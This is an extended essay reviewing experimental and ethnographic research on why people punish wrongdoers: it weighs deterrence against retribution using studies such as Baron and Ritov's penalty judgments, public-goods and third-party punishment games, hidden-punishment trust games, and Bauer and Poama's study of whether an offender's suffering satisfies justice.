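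*When does the chance of getting caught matter?* (Kim, 2026), a master's thesis that has not been peer reviewed, reports five experiments in which people consistently recommended harsher punishment for property crimes when the offender was less likely to be caught, though the increase was smaller than economists would prescribe. For crimes involving bodily harm, the chance of being caught made no difference. If these results hold up, people can follow the logic of deterrence for theft, so a failure to understand it does not explain why they disregard it for assault.

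### The moral-heuristics account

Baron and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explain such judgments as the work of moral heuristics. Baron (1994), in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, suggests that people start with rules that have good consequences in a limited set of cases and then apply them too widely, until their commitment to the rules has come loose from the purpose the rules once served. Sunstein (2025), in *The Outrage Heuristic*, names the rule that he thinks governs punishment. Applied to the vaccine company, the argument has four premises:

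1. People decide how much to punish by how outraged they are.
2. In ordinary cases, this does roughly what deterrence requires.
3. People follow the rule without checking whether it does so in the case at hand.
4. The point of punishing is to prevent harm.

It follows that anyone who demands the full penalty from the vaccine company has made a mistake.

The first premise has the most evidence. Sunstein reports that when people rate personal injury cases on scales from one to six, their outrage strongly predicts how severely they want to punish, and the ratings of one group of six or twelve people predict those of another. But we would expect the same correlation if outrage and punishment both reflected a judgment about desert. A man who thinks the pill manufacturer behaved wickedly will be angry with it and will also think it deserves a heavy penalty. There is evidence that people use the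 anger itself, because anger can affect how they punish even when it has nothing to do with the defendant. In 1998 Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock found that people who had just watched a film clip of a bully beating up a boy were more punitive in unrelated negligence cases. So outrage probably affects how severely people punish, although the size of the harm and of the company also affect the sums they award.

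The second premise is plausible up to a point. Graver wrongs usually cause more outrage, and Bentham thought that they justified more punishment as a deterrent. But outrage is a poor guide to deterrence when crimes are hard to detect, because a low chance of capture justifies a heavier penalty as a deterrent without by itself making the crime more outrageous. Baron's account also needs a historical claim, that people acquired the rule *because* it prevented harm. The experiments do not test this claim. They show that people choose different penalties from those a utilitarian would, which is compatible with many explanations of where the rule came from. If people now follow the rule regardless of its purpose, then punishment, like money for a miser, starts to look like a means that has become an end.

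Baron and Ritov's later experiments are good evidence for the third premise, since some people changed their answers as soon as they had something to compare. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) argues more generally that people who judge cases one at a time produce a pattern of judgments they would reject if they could see it whole. But judging cases one at a time does not explain the vaccine result, because the researchers presented the two versions together and explained what the penalty would do.

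People may have considered those consequences and not believed them. Companies often warn that a penalty will drive them out of a market, and people might have thought that this one was bluffing or that a competitor would take over. They might also have expected the secret to leak, or the insurer to raise its premiums after paying out. Even people who believed the consequences might have worried that if courts were lenient with any company that might withdraw a useful product, other companies would have a reason to make the same threat.

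This last worry gives someone who punishes to deter a reason to stick to a fixed penalty, and Baron himself makes the general argument for this in *Heuristics and biases in equity judgments* (1993). He describes a teacher who refuses all requests for extra time on assignments. Some students deserve an extension, but she would make mistakes in picking them out, and might do less harm overall by refusing everyone. Baron concludes that a judgment that departs from the utilitarian standard is only *prima facie* irrational, since a critic still has to show that some other way of judging would do better.

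Fixed penalties may deter better than variable ones. *Criminal Law and Behavioral Law and Economics* argues on psychological grounds that criminals prefer an uncertain sentence and a known chance of capture. If so, the state should make sentences predictable and policing unpredictable. This is a good reason for judges not to work out a new penalty for every defendant, but a much weaker reason to ignore the chance of detection when setting penalties. A legislature could announce in advance that toxic dumping carries a heavier sentence than equally serious crimes that are easier to detect, and every dumper would know what to expect.

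### Whose mistake?

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. When psychologists study errors in logic or probability, they have a standard that nobody seriously disputes. Many people who read about Linda, a fictional woman with a history of political activism, judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They can see that this is impossible once someone points out that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But a retributivist who reads that the penalty will deter nobody sees no mistake to correct, because she wasn't trying to deter anyone.

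In *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics* (2005), a reply to his critics, Sunstein argues that we can identify moral errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. We can do this when people's penalties defeat an aim they hold themselves, as with the participants who agreed that the odds mattered once they saw the cases together. To call other people's penalties errors, we would have to assume that they also want deterrence above all.

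Baron's stated standard is utilitarianism. He says that even if its critics are correct, comparing people's judgments with it will still explain why those judgments, "correct or not", could fail to bring about the best consequences. He defends the standard by asking which principles we would each want others to follow, given our *nonmoral* goals. He leaves out moral goals to avoid assuming the beliefs in dispute. This may be a fair way to argue about what justifies punishment, but it cannot show that people don't value desert as an end, because it excludes any such value from the start.

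Even people whose answers agree with the optimal deterrence formula may have some other goal. A LessWrong reader commenting on *The Wrath of Kahneman* would want lighter penalties if the authorities detected every crime, as the formula recommends, but the reader's stated reason is fear of an all-powerful state.

### Telling a misapplied rule from a different goal

Suppose a woman has demanded the full penalty from the vaccine company, and an interviewer convinces her that the penalty will force parents to use a worse vaccine and that more children will fall ill. If she wanted to prevent harm and had followed a rule without thinking, she should regard her first answer as a mistake and choose a lower penalty in similar cases without being prompted. Lowering the penalty wouldn't by itself show which motive she had, because a retributivist might also lower it for the children's sake. But a retributivist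 would still feel that the company had been punished less than it deserved.

The interviewer could then offer each of them a way to make the guilty managers suffer that doesn't harm patients and deters nobody, such as quietly cutting the pensions of executives who have already retired. Someone who had misapplied a deterrent rule would have no reason to accept once she understood the offer, but the retributivist would accept if she thought the managers deserved it.

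A second test could show whether people use outrage as a heuristic for deterrence or for desert. Baron and Sunstein measure it against deterrence, but people might use their anger as a quick guide to what a wrongdoer deserves. An experimenter could make people angrier with an unrelated film clip, have them set a penalty for a company, then tell them the film had probably inflated the penalty and let them revise it. If they revise it by asking how badly the company behaved, they were using outrage to estimate desert, whereas if they ask how large a penalty would make companies careful, they were using it to estimate what deterrence requires.

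Baron and Ritov's comparison of adjacent cases is the closest study so far to these tests, and it suggests that both kinds of people exist. Some participants adjusted the penalty to the chance of detection when they could compare cases, while others thought it unfair to do so. But the comparison may have influenced their answers, since showing two cases that differ only in the chance of detection implies that the chance should matter. Participants who adjusted the penalty may have been correcting an oversight or guessing what the researchers wanted. One way to find out would be to ask them again a month later about a single case.

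## Paying to punish strangers in one-shot games

It costs nothing to tell a researcher that a company should pay a million dollars or that a thief should go to prison for a year. Economists have therefore studied punishment in games with real money, where players must pay to punish. The players are anonymous strangers who meet only once, so a punisher can't expect to get her money back through better treatment later. If people still punish, they must want something other than money.

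### The public-goods game

Suppose four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays every player 0.4 tokens, whoever contributed it. A token therefore earns 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to its contributor. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 80 × 0.4 = 32 tokens. If three contribute everything and the fourth, a free rider, keeps his 20, the contributors end with 60 × 0.4 = 24 each and the free rider with 24 + 20 = 44. Each player does better by keeping his tokens whatever the others do, but if they all keep them, each ends with only 20.

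In the version with punishment, the players then see what everyone contributed and can pay to reduce each other's earnings. Every token a player spends takes three from the person she punishes. If one contributor spends 4 tokens, her earnings drop from 24 to 20 and the free rider's drop from 44 to 32, which is what he would have earned by contributing. Someone who cared only about money would never do this, because the round is over and she won't meet him again. So a free rider who thinks everyone cares only about money would not expect to be punished.

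Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran this game with 240 students in Zurich and published the results in 2002. The students played six rounds with punishment and six without, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups so that no two students met twice. Eighty-four per cent of the students punished at least once, and about a third did so more than five times. In roughly three quarters of cases, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. Contributions rose when players could punish and collapsed when they couldn't. Fehr and Gächter had already found in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999) that players punished free riders more heavily the further their contributions fell below the group's standard.

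Fehr and Gächter called this "altruistic punishment" because the punisher pays and other people benefit. But every punisher in this game is also a victim, since the free rider has gained from the tokens she contributed. She may punish because she is angry about how he treated her, or because she dislikes ending up with less than he has.

### A bystander with 50 points

Fehr and Urs Fischbacher removed the punisher's personal loss in a 2004 study. They adapted the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In their version, the dictator had 100 points and could give away up to 50, the recipient had none, and a third player had 50. The third player could spend her points to reduce the dictator's earnings, again taking away three points for each one she spent. The instructions used the term "deduction points" and never mentioned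 punishment.

If the dictator keeps everything and the third player does nothing, the dictator ends with 100 points, the recipient with 0 and the third player with 50. If the third player spends 14 points on deductions, they end with 58, 0 and 36. She loses 14 points and the recipient gains nothing, so a third player who cares only about her own money will never punish, however little the dictator gives.

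Sixty-six students played the game once each, 22 of them as third parties. About 60 per cent of the third parties paid to punish at each level of giving below an equal split. When the dictator gave nothing, they spent 14 points on average, or about 4 of their 15 Swiss francs. For every 10 points by which the dictator fell short of an equal split, they spent another 2.8 points, which took 8.4 points from him. The dictator still gained slightly by keeping more, since he lost only 8.4 of every extra 10 points he kept.

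Another 72 students played a prisoner's dilemma with an observer. Two players had 10 points each, and each could keep them or send them to the other, in which case the experimenter tripled them. When one player sent his points and the other kept hers, 11 of the 24 observers punished her. When both kept their points, only 5 of the 24 punished, and they punished lightly. The observers were responding to more than the act itself, since keeping your points is worse when the other player has sent you his.

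Victims punish harder than bystanders. In further experiments by Fehr and Fischbacher, players could punish either the dictator who had given them money or a dictator from another group. For every 10 points a dictator's gift fell short of an equal split, players spent about 4.5 points punishing their own dictator and 2.1 punishing the stranger's. In *Norm Enforcement*, Carpenter and Matthews also found that third-party punishment was weaker. Desert alone would not easily explain this gap, since a mean split is just as wrong when it happens to someone else. Victims probably have a grievance on top of any wish for justice. Bystanders may also be less willing to pay for punishment, even if they think the dictator deserves just as much of it.

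### The same games in 15 populations

Students in Zurich are unlike most people, so Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, ran similar games with 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya and wage workers in Accra. The stake was a day's local wage. In the third-party game, the observer received half a day's wage and could give up a fifth of it to take three times the amount given up from the dictator. With a stake of $100, a dictator who gave $10 would keep $90. If the observer punished him, he would end up with $60 and she would have $40 instead of $50.

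Overall, two thirds of observers would pay to punish a dictator who gave nothing. The share ranged from about 28 per cent among the Hadza and the Tsimane of Bolivia to over 90 per cent among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. In every population that played this game, people punished less often as the split became more equal. Age, sex, schooling, income and similar factors explained little of the difference between populations.

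The researchers also used the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can refuse the offer and leave both players with nothing. Refusing a tenth of the stake costs the recipient a tenth of a day's wage and the other player nine times as much. On average 56.5 per cent refused such an offer, but in five societies fewer than 15 per cent did. In six populations, some people also refused offers of more than half, which is hard to explain by either desert or deterrence.

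These results make it unlikely that costly punishment is found only in rich countries or universities. They also show that the amount people will pay to punish depends heavily on where they grew up. Some punishers may have acted only because their neighbours expect it, a motive Sripada and Stich would count as a desire to comply with a norm. Henrich and colleagues suggest that local norms and an inherited readiness to learn them evolved together.

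### Harm that was meant and harm that was not

In these games, a mean player intends to be mean and also leaves someone worse off. Hechler and Kessler (2022) varied the intention separately from the harm, in a game where American adults paid to punish as victims or as third parties. The editorial *What Drives Second- and Third-Party Punishment?* reports the conclusion that retribution drives punishment in both roles.

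Intention bears on desert, because most people think that someone who causes harm by accident deserves less punishment. The effect of intention on punishment also counts against envy as the whole explanation, since a simple wish to even up the payoffs would be as strong after an accident as after a deliberate wrong. It counts much less against deterrence, because a threat can't stop people from doing what they never meant to do. Bentham listed unintentional acts among the cases where punishment is useless for this reason.

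### Whether the design produces the punishment

In 2013 Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough argued that third-party punishment might largely be an artefact of how experimenters look for it. The observer in Zurich could spend her money only on punishment, which hints that she was supposed to punish. She also had to say in advance how she would respond to every possible split. Economists call this the strategy method, and it requires people to predict how angry they will be. In the researchers' own experiment, designed to avoid such problems, victims of unfairness still punished but witnesses did not. The witnesses' feelings were closer to envy of the unfair player's gains than to moral anger. A second experiment suggested that people who only imagine witnessing unfairness overestimate how it would make them feel.

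Jillian Jordan, Katherine McAuliffe and David Rand tested two of these suspicions in 2016. They had some observers respond only to what the dictator had done, and they varied how much money observers had, since a richer observer has less to envy. Poorer observers reported more envy, but neither change significantly affected how much people punished. Punishment was correlated with anger but not with envy. Fehr and Fischbacher's data are also evidence against envy as the motive. When both players in the prisoner's dilemma kept their points, the observer was better off than either of them, yet a fifth of observers punished.

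These replies don't address the hint that the experiment is a test of participants' sense of justice. In 2018 Pedersen and colleagues reported five experiments in which that hint was much weaker. A stranger insulted the participants, or insulted a friend or another stranger in front of them, and the participants then had a chance to retaliate. They punished people who had insulted them and, to a lesser degree, people who had insulted their friends. When the victim was a stranger, they were mildly angry but generally did nothing, except in one experiment where they may have wanted to avoid the disapproval of other bystanders.

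One could reply that an insult is a minor wrong, which a bystander may reasonably leave to the victim to answer. An unfair split is also easier to judge, because an equal split is the obvious standard and any shortfall can be measured against it. That would explain why outsiders punish unfair splits but not insults. But accepting this explanation means granting that bystanders who pay to punish when an experimenter gives them the means may not go looking for the chance. If so, the 60 per cent in Zurich is an estimate of how many people are willing to punish when prompted, and is weak evidence of how often they want to unprompted.

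### When the victim can be compensated

The observers in Zurich could do nothing for the recipient. Heffner and FeldmanHall (2019), in *Why we don't always punish*, gave people that option. In their first experiment, 150 Americans played a game in which another player proposed how to split a dollar, at worst keeping 90 cents and leaving them 10. They then chose either to reverse the split, so that they got 90 cents and the other player 10, or to raise their own share without changing the other player's.

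When the second option offered little, most people reversed the split, which a desire for money could explain. Once it offered the full 90 cents, the share who chose to punish fell by almost 50 percentage points, and most let the other player keep his 90 cents. The severity of the punishment doesn't explain this. In other rounds, participants got 90 cents either way and chose whether to also take money from the other player. The amount they could take ranged from 10 to 80 cents and made no reliable difference. The pattern was similar when people decided on behalf of someone else.

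Punishing cost nothing in these rounds, so the result is some evidence against the view that people badly want wrongdoers to suffer. However, participants had to choose between two packages of payoffs. In the second experiment, 200 people set each player's final payoff separately, so they could compensate themselves fully and still choose any payoff for the other player. On average they left him with about 50 cents, which after a 90–10 split meant taking away 40 cents when they had nothing to gain by it.

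He would have had fifty cents if he had split the dollar fairly. Individual choices may have varied widely, but the average suggests that people wanted to take back his unfair gain and had little interest in hurting him further. Whether this counts as retribution depends on how one describes the wrong. A retributivist might say that a greedy person deserves to lose what he grabbed. Someone who simply likes equal shares would also take away the 40 cents, though she would then have no reason to raise her own payoff above 50. Either way, in games without compensation, much of what looks like a wish to punish may be a wish to put things right for the victim. Baron and Ritov similarly found that people set higher penalties when the victim received the money.

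### From the laboratory to the village

In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala distinguished two readings of these experiments: a narrow one, that they measure a psychological tendency under controlled conditions, and a wide one, that they reproduce what keeps people cooperating outside the laboratory. Guala accepted the narrow reading but found no evidence that the small egalitarian societies anthropologists study rely on individuals who punish others at a loss to themselves. He said that communities that manage shared resources usually have institutions that organise punishment and place little burden on those who carry it out.

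Manvir Singh and Zachary Garfield looked for third-party punishment among the Mentawai, who grow sago and raise pigs on the Indonesian island of Siberut. They collected 444 cases of theft, adultery, sorcery and other wrongs. In 2022, they reported that no third party had directly punished anyone in the 302 cases with reliable details. Wrongdoers usually paid the victim a penalty called *tulou*, roughly twice the value of what they had taken or destroyed. Only victims and their close relatives or spouses demanded it. In the four cases where someone refused to pay and had property seized, the victim's side seized it. About 17 per cent of wrongs led to no payment.

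Outsiders were often present, but they acted as mediators. In one case, a man's deer trap killed a neighbour's cow, worth about ten large pigs. About thirty people came to the meeting, many from other clans, and the two officials in charge persuaded the cow's owner to drop his demand for a chainsaw and a second cow.

The Mentawai want wrongdoers to pay more than compensation, and they ask for more when the offender acted deliberately, had done it before or tried to hide it. The deterrence formula recommends a higher penalty for a hidden theft because it is harder to detect. But people may also ask for more because they think hiding a theft makes it worse.

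Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues later coded thousands of ethnographic passages from 60 mostly nonindustrial societies for a much broader study, *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*. They found third-party punishment in about 94 per cent of the societies and punishment by victims in about 67 per cent. This evidence suggests that the Mentawai are unusual.

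Garfield and colleagues, however, include courts, police and statements about what ought to happen to wrongdoers, whereas Singh and Garfield recorded what individuals did. In preliminary coding, about 38 per cent of the passages on punishment for the community's sake describe institutions and 27 per cent describe punishment without them. Even without institutions, people often act together. The Copper Inuit chose an avenger after a killing, and among the Ona of Tierra del Fuego the community executed dangerous men. Both studies fit Guala's suggestion that outsiders punish mostly when a group has agreed to it, and rarely step in alone.

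For the question of motive, only the narrow reading matters. A person can want strangers to get what they deserve and still stay out of a village quarrel, because a real thief or his brothers may hit back. An anonymous game removes that danger, but it may also create a situation that nobody's instincts are prepared for. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby objected, in remarks reported by the British Psychological Society, that anonymous punishment would have been "rare to nonexistent" in our ancestors' small groups. If he is right, players may behave partly as though others were watching, even when they know that nobody is.

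### What the price rules out

The expectation of financial gain can't explain why people pay to punish strangers in one-shot games, because the rules guarantee that the punisher won't come out ahead. She may still be punishing to deter rather than for its own sake, since deterrence can also benefit other people. Elster (2005) describes how one player punishes another for failing to cooperate, and the offender then cooperates with a third person in a later game. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment this could happen within minutes, since free riders went straight into new groups. A student who spent 4 tokens on punishing a free rider might have been trying to protect the free rider's next three partners.

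Punishment has less scope to deter in the single-round dictator game. The dictator chose without knowing what the observer would do, and then the game ended, so the observer's decision could not improve his behaviour in the experiment. Losing 42 points could still make him less greedy towards people afterwards, and an observer might consider that prospect worth 4 francs. Or she may take his meanness as a sign of how he would treat her. Max Krasnow and colleagues found in 2016 that observers made this inference and that it predicted how much they punished, although they were anonymous and had no future dealings to protect.

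Observers punish more when the split is less fair, but either retribution or deterrence could explain this, just as either could explain why people punish serious crimes more harshly. In all of these games, the offender finds out that he has lost money and can usually guess why, so he could learn from it. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to let people pay to punish someone who will never know he was punished.

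## Punishment the offender never learns about

In an experiment in Zurich, Crockett and colleagues let players pay to take money from someone who had abused another person's trust. In some rounds, the offender would never find out that anyone had punished him.

### A trust game with hidden deductions

The game has three anonymous players: a punisher, a bystander and a trustee. The punisher and the bystander each start with 5 Swiss francs, which they can entrust to the trustee. The experimenters multiply any entrusted money by a number between 2 and 6, and the trustee then returns none, a quarter or half of it to the person who entrusted it. Trusting pays if the trustee is generous, but anyone who trusts a selfish trustee loses 5 francs.

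The trustee decides how much to return to either the punisher or the bystander, and a computer decides for the other. The punisher is a victim if the trustee decides to return nothing to the punisher, and a third party if the trustee decides for the bystander. The punisher then receives another 5 francs and can spend them to reduce the trustee's earnings by two francs for every franc spent.

Suppose both players entrust their 5 francs and the multiplier is 4, so the trustee holds 40. He returns nothing to the punisher, and the computer returns 10 to the bystander. The trustee now has 30 francs, the bystander 10 and the punisher the 5 he has just received. If the punisher spends 2 francs on punishment, he ends with 3 and the trustee with 26.

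The trustee received a written message revealing open punishment, but no message about hidden punishment. He couldn't infer hidden punishment from his payment either, because he didn't know how much money he had held or how much the computer had returned. The punishers had to pass a quiz on this difference before starting. In a further set of games, the computer decided both returns, so an unfair return was not the trustee's fault.

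Crockett and colleagues worked out when each motive would lead someone to punish unfair returns more than fair ones:

| Motive | Open | Hidden | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Yes | No | No |
| Retribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dislike of the payoffs (envy, spite or inequality aversion) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What the punishers did

The punishers were 111 men with an average age of 23. Each played 54 games with different people, whose choices the researchers had collected in advance, and received the payoff from one game picked at random.

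Victims punished most when the trustee returned nothing, even when he would never find out about the punishment, which a wish to deter him can't explain. They also punished him more when he had chosen how much to return than when the computer had chosen the same amount, which a dislike of the payoffs can't fully explain. But victims punished still more when the trustee would find out, which they would have no reason to do if they cared only about taking the money he deserved to lose.

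The evidence for third parties is weaker. They were more likely to punish unfair returns than fair ones when the punishment was hidden (p = 0.017), but the difference in how much they spent on punishment narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). They punished deliberate returns more than returns chosen by the computer only when the return was zero. Crockett and colleagues call their evidence for pure retribution "unambiguous", which is too strong for the third-party results.

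Victims also had the stronger retributive motive, measured by how much more they spent on hidden punishment when the trustee was responsible. Desert alone doesn't explain this, just as it didn't explain why victims punished harder in Fehr and Fischbacher's games. Crockett and colleagues define retribution as a desire to make people who violate norms suffer, which covers revenge as well as just deserts. So even if the experiment shows that people want something other than deterrence, it doesn't follow that they all want justice.

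After the last game, the men rated how much each motive had influenced them. Retribution averaged only 1.75 on a 5-point scale, compared with 3.06 for deterrence. Men who rated deterrence higher tended to increase their spending more when the trustee would find out (r = 0.42). Ratings for retribution were unrelated to spending on hidden punishment of deliberate unfairness (r = 0.02), or to anything else the men did. The researchers suggest that people may not recognise retribution as a motive or may not want to admit it. However, the published p-values imply that these correlations come from about 45 men rather than all 111, and a modest relationship could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

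### Delay, ignorance and timing

In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) delayed the news of punishment instead of withholding it permanently. They had 132 people from Boston universities play the same public-goods game as Fehr and Gächter's students, in groups that changed every round. Some players learned after each round how much the others had punished them. The rest learned only the total, after ten rounds, so punishing a free rider could not improve his behaviour towards his next partners.

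Players still punished when feedback came late. In an average round, the share who punished was about 13 percentage points higher than with immediate feedback, though that increase may reflect differences between sessions, since only two of the six gave immediate feedback. The results count against the idea that people punish free riders mainly to protect the next group. They don't rule out deterrence altogether, because a free rider who learned his total at the end could still behave better after leaving the laboratory.

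Players also contributed more when the news came late, giving 60 to 65 per cent of their tokens instead of 35 to 45 per cent. Fudenberg and Pathak suggest that players correctly expected others to punish free riders. Punishment can therefore deter people who have not yet seen it. Someone who wants to deter others has a reason to be known for punishing, but no reason to carry out a punishment that nobody will ever discover.

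Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues (2013), in *Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound*, were concerned that people may also punish to tell the offender that they disapprove, if he will know about the punishment. In their first study, 74 Americans imagined a game in which one player could destroy another's money without gaining anything. Participants could pay one or two dollars to reduce the destroyer's bonus. Some read that he knew about the bonus and would learn of any deduction, and others read that he would never know.

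A later study used real money and made punishment free. One player was due to receive 20 tokens, worth 12 cents each, and a second could destroy up to 10 of them. The punisher had 10 tokens and could cancel some or all of the 10 due to the destroyer. When the punishment was secret, the destroyer didn't know he was due any tokens, so he couldn't notice they were missing. Nadelhoffer and colleagues found that people were no less likely to punish when the offender wouldn't find out, in both the imagined game and the real one.

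This seems to conflict with the Zurich result, but the real-money study may have been too small to detect a modest difference. It divided 180 participants among five conditions, only two of which included punishers. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly seventy people decided whether to punish, and each saw only one version, whereas every punisher in Zurich made decisions of both kinds.

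In *Third-Party Punishment*, Tan and Xiao (2018) always let the offender find out about the punishment but varied when. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma could each propose punishing the other, and a third party decided whether to approve each proposal and how much to deduct. The proposer paid a fixed fee if the third party approved, while the third party paid nothing. In one version, the players saw the third party's decisions before choosing whether to cooperate, so the threat of punishment could make them cooperate. In the other, they saw the decisions only after choosing.

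Individuals approved 59 per cent of proposals to punish defectors when the decision could deter and 57 per cent when it couldn't. Groups of three, who had to agree by exchanging messages, approved 43 per cent and 24 per cent. The difference between the groups' figures was clearest when a cooperator asked to punish a defector. Groups approved 57 per cent of these requests when the decision could deter and 34 per cent when it couldn't. There were only about 30 individuals or groups in each version, so the figures are uncertain. Even so, the individuals seem to have given little weight to deterrence, while discussion may have led groups to consider what the punishment would achieve.

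Nockur, Kesberg and colleagues (2022), in a paper also called *Why Do We Punish?*, used the Zurich design with 149 participants and found the opposite effect of secrecy. People punished selfish decisions more when the offender would *not* find out. When punishing in secret, they also punished deliberate selfishness more than selfish outcomes chosen by a computer. Both differences appeared when only one group member could punish, but not when every member could.

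Together, the experiments give good evidence that many people will punish even when the punishment cannot deter the offender. Their results differ on whether people punish more, less or the same when the offender will learn he was punished.

### What hiding the punishment leaves in place

Hidden punishment alone does not rule out inequality aversion. A punisher with 5 francs may want to bring a trustee with 30 closer to his own level, even if the trustee never finds out. The computer control answers most of this objection, because it produces the same inequality with no one to blame. But people might dislike inequality more when somebody has chosen it, and that dislike is harder to distinguish from a belief that the person deserves to lose money.

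The real-money game run by Nadelhoffer and colleagues also helps separate punishment from a wish for equal payoffs. If the destroyer destroys 10 tokens belonging to the player with 20, all three players have 10. Cancelling any of the destroyer's tokens would then create inequality, so someone who wanted equal payoffs should not punish him. However, the destroyer can look like an egalitarian, since he has only brought the richest player down to everyone else's level. This makes his act a doubtful example of a wrong, though it would not explain why people punished it. Punishing him was also free, so the results show little about how much people wanted to do it.

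Habit is harder to rule out. In ordinary life, wrongdoers usually find out when someone punishes them, so people may punish without considering whether the offender will know. The Zurich punishers had as much time as they wanted, and they distinguished between open and hidden punishment, so they weren't simply acting by reflex. But someone who punished partly to deter and partly from habit would also spend less on hidden punishment but still spend something.

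Giving people much more experience of hidden punishment could test whether they punish out of habit. Those who are only following a rule from ordinary life should gradually stop once they understand that it achieves nothing here, while those who want the offender to lose money should continue. In Fudenberg and Pathak's experiment, nearly a third of players still punished in the last round, but ten or twenty rounds may be too few to unlearn a habit of many years.

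A punisher might also want to look just, even if the trustee never learns of the punishment. The experimenters recorded every decision, and the men knew the study was about how they treated unfair people. They might have cared about their reputation even in a game where nobody else could identify them. Tan and Xiao mention work by Kriss and colleagues that distinguishes people who enjoy punishing from those who feel obliged to punish because of how it will make them look.

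The questionnaire is slight evidence against this explanation, because men who wanted to impress the experimenter with their desire for retribution would be unlikely to rate that motive so low afterwards. But they could have wanted him to think they opposed unfairness, which sounds better than wanting someone to suffer.

Punishers might still want to think well of themselves if the experimenters could not see what they did. A punisher might care little whether the trustee lost 4 francs but feel like a coward for letting him keep them. He would still have to believe that a just person punishes in such a case, so he would accept desert as a standard without wanting the trustee's loss for its own sake. Batson's test for guilt would also distinguish these motives. If the punishment took effect only when the punisher passed a difficult task, someone who wanted the trustee to lose the money would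 try harder than someone who only wanted to feel just.

### Why open punishment was higher in Zurich

In the study by Crockett and colleagues, punishers spent more when the offender would learn about the punishment. The obvious explanation is that they also wanted to deter him from treating the next person the same way. *What Drives Second- and Third-Party Punishment?* mistakenly cites the study as finding no difference.

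But knowing about the punishment can also make it more painful. A trustee who unknowingly earns 26 francs instead of 30 may leave happy, while one who reads that somebody took the money may feel ashamed or angry. A punisher who wants him to suffer therefore gets more suffering for the same price when the punishment is open. Crockett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and cite experiments in which dictators gave more when they expected a written message from the recipient, which suggests that people mind being criticised even when it costs them no money. If this is why people punished more when the punishment was open, the hidden condition underestimates how much they will pay for retribution.

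The men who said they wanted to deter responded most to whether the trustee would find out, which gives some support to deterrence. However, a man who wanted the trustee to know that someone disapproved of him might also have said he was discouraging bad behaviour. Studies that vary what the offender understands test for that wish more directly.

Retribution could also make people take less money when the offender will find out. If shame adds to his suffering, a punisher who wants that suffering to match the wrong needs to take fewer francs. Crockett and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who could tell an unfair player how they felt did so instead of taking his money. Something similar may have happened in the experiment by Nockur and colleagues, where people punished less when the punishment was open. Deterrence does not easily explain that result, because people who punish to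 deter have no reason to punish more in secret.

An experimenter could distinguish between the two readings of the Zurich result by telling punishers that the trustee had already begun to return half of the money in every later game. Punishers would then have little reason to send him a message as a deterrent, but any who wanted him to feel the punishment would still pay extra for him to know about it.

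## What satisfies the punisher

The experiments with hidden punishment suggest that many people want something besides deterrence, but they don't show what. People might want the offender to suffer, they might want him to understand that he did wrong, or they might simply want to stop feeling angry. Batson and Shaw's idea that a motive loses its force once the person reaches the goal can help distinguish these possibilities. If a victim is content as soon as the offender suffers, even if he doesn't understand why, she probably wanted him to suffer. If she stays dissatisfied until he understands why, she wanted more than his suffering.

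Someone who wants the guilty to suffer for what they did wants punishment as an end, while someone who punishes to feel better uses it as a means, though not to deter anyone. A wish for the offender to understand could fit either description, depending on whether the punisher values his understanding for itself or for its effect on what he does afterwards.

### Whether suffering is enough

The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that the deserved suffering of guilty people is enough for justice, and that most of us would agree if we thought about serious crimes. Bauer and Poama (2020), in *Does suffering suffice?*, tested this online with 881 people. They read about David Chadwick, who beat and raped a woman he had picked up in his car. In the story, a head injury soon afterwards made it practically impossible for him to reoffend, and his sentence would have no effect on people like him.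 A court gave him ten years without early release.

The researchers then varied how David felt in prison. They also varied whether he tried to make amends by writing apology letters to his victim and asking to work for an organisation that helps abused women. Participants rated how far justice had been done, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (fully). The averages were:

| David's mood in prison | Made no amends | Tried to make amends |
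|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 4.93 | 6.27 |
| Neither happy nor unhappy | 5.43 | 6.49 |
| Very unhappy | 5.61 | 6.72 |

Bauer and Poama asked people how complete justice was in the case of David, who had committed a crime. Ratings were about 0.6 points higher when David was very unhappy rather than very happy, and about 1.2 points higher when he tried to make amends. They conclude that suffering alone is not enough, but acknowledge that his amends may have had the larger effect partly because they took up more of the text.

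David's mood had only a small effect, but it is some evidence that people value an offender's suffering for its own sake, because the story had removed the usual practical benefits. The experiment may also understate how much suffering matters, because David lost ten years of freedom in every version, and some participants may have thought this was the suffering he deserved, however cheerful he was. Moore could also reply that apologising to a victim is a further good, separate from justice. Bauer and Poama answer that accepting less justice than one could have means accepting some injustice. But even an unhappy and apologetic David scored only 6.72, so participants probably had some other complaint, perhaps about the length of the sentence.

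The same people then answered general questions about punishment, and the results depended on the wording. When they named its most important aim in their own words, 12 per cent mentioned suffering, compared with 35 per cent for deterrence, 32 per cent for rehabilitation and 23 per cent for making offenders aware of what they had done. Yet 70 per cent scored above the midpoint on a scale of agreement that criminals deserve to suffer even if nobody benefits. Bauer and Poama suspect that some of them read the question as being about punishment already justified for another reason. The answers needn't conflict, because a person can want offenders to suffer for its own sake and still care more about preventing crime.

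### When bad luck does the punishing

If people want only for the offender to suffer, the cause of his suffering shouldn't matter. In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?* gives the example of a scheming colleague whose trousers rip during a presentation. *What gives victims satisfaction when they seek revenge?* (Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt, 2011) describes two rival hypotheses. Under the comparative suffering hypothesis, such bad luck is enough to satisfy the victim. Under the understanding hypothesis, revenge satisfies the victim only if the offender realises why it happened to him.

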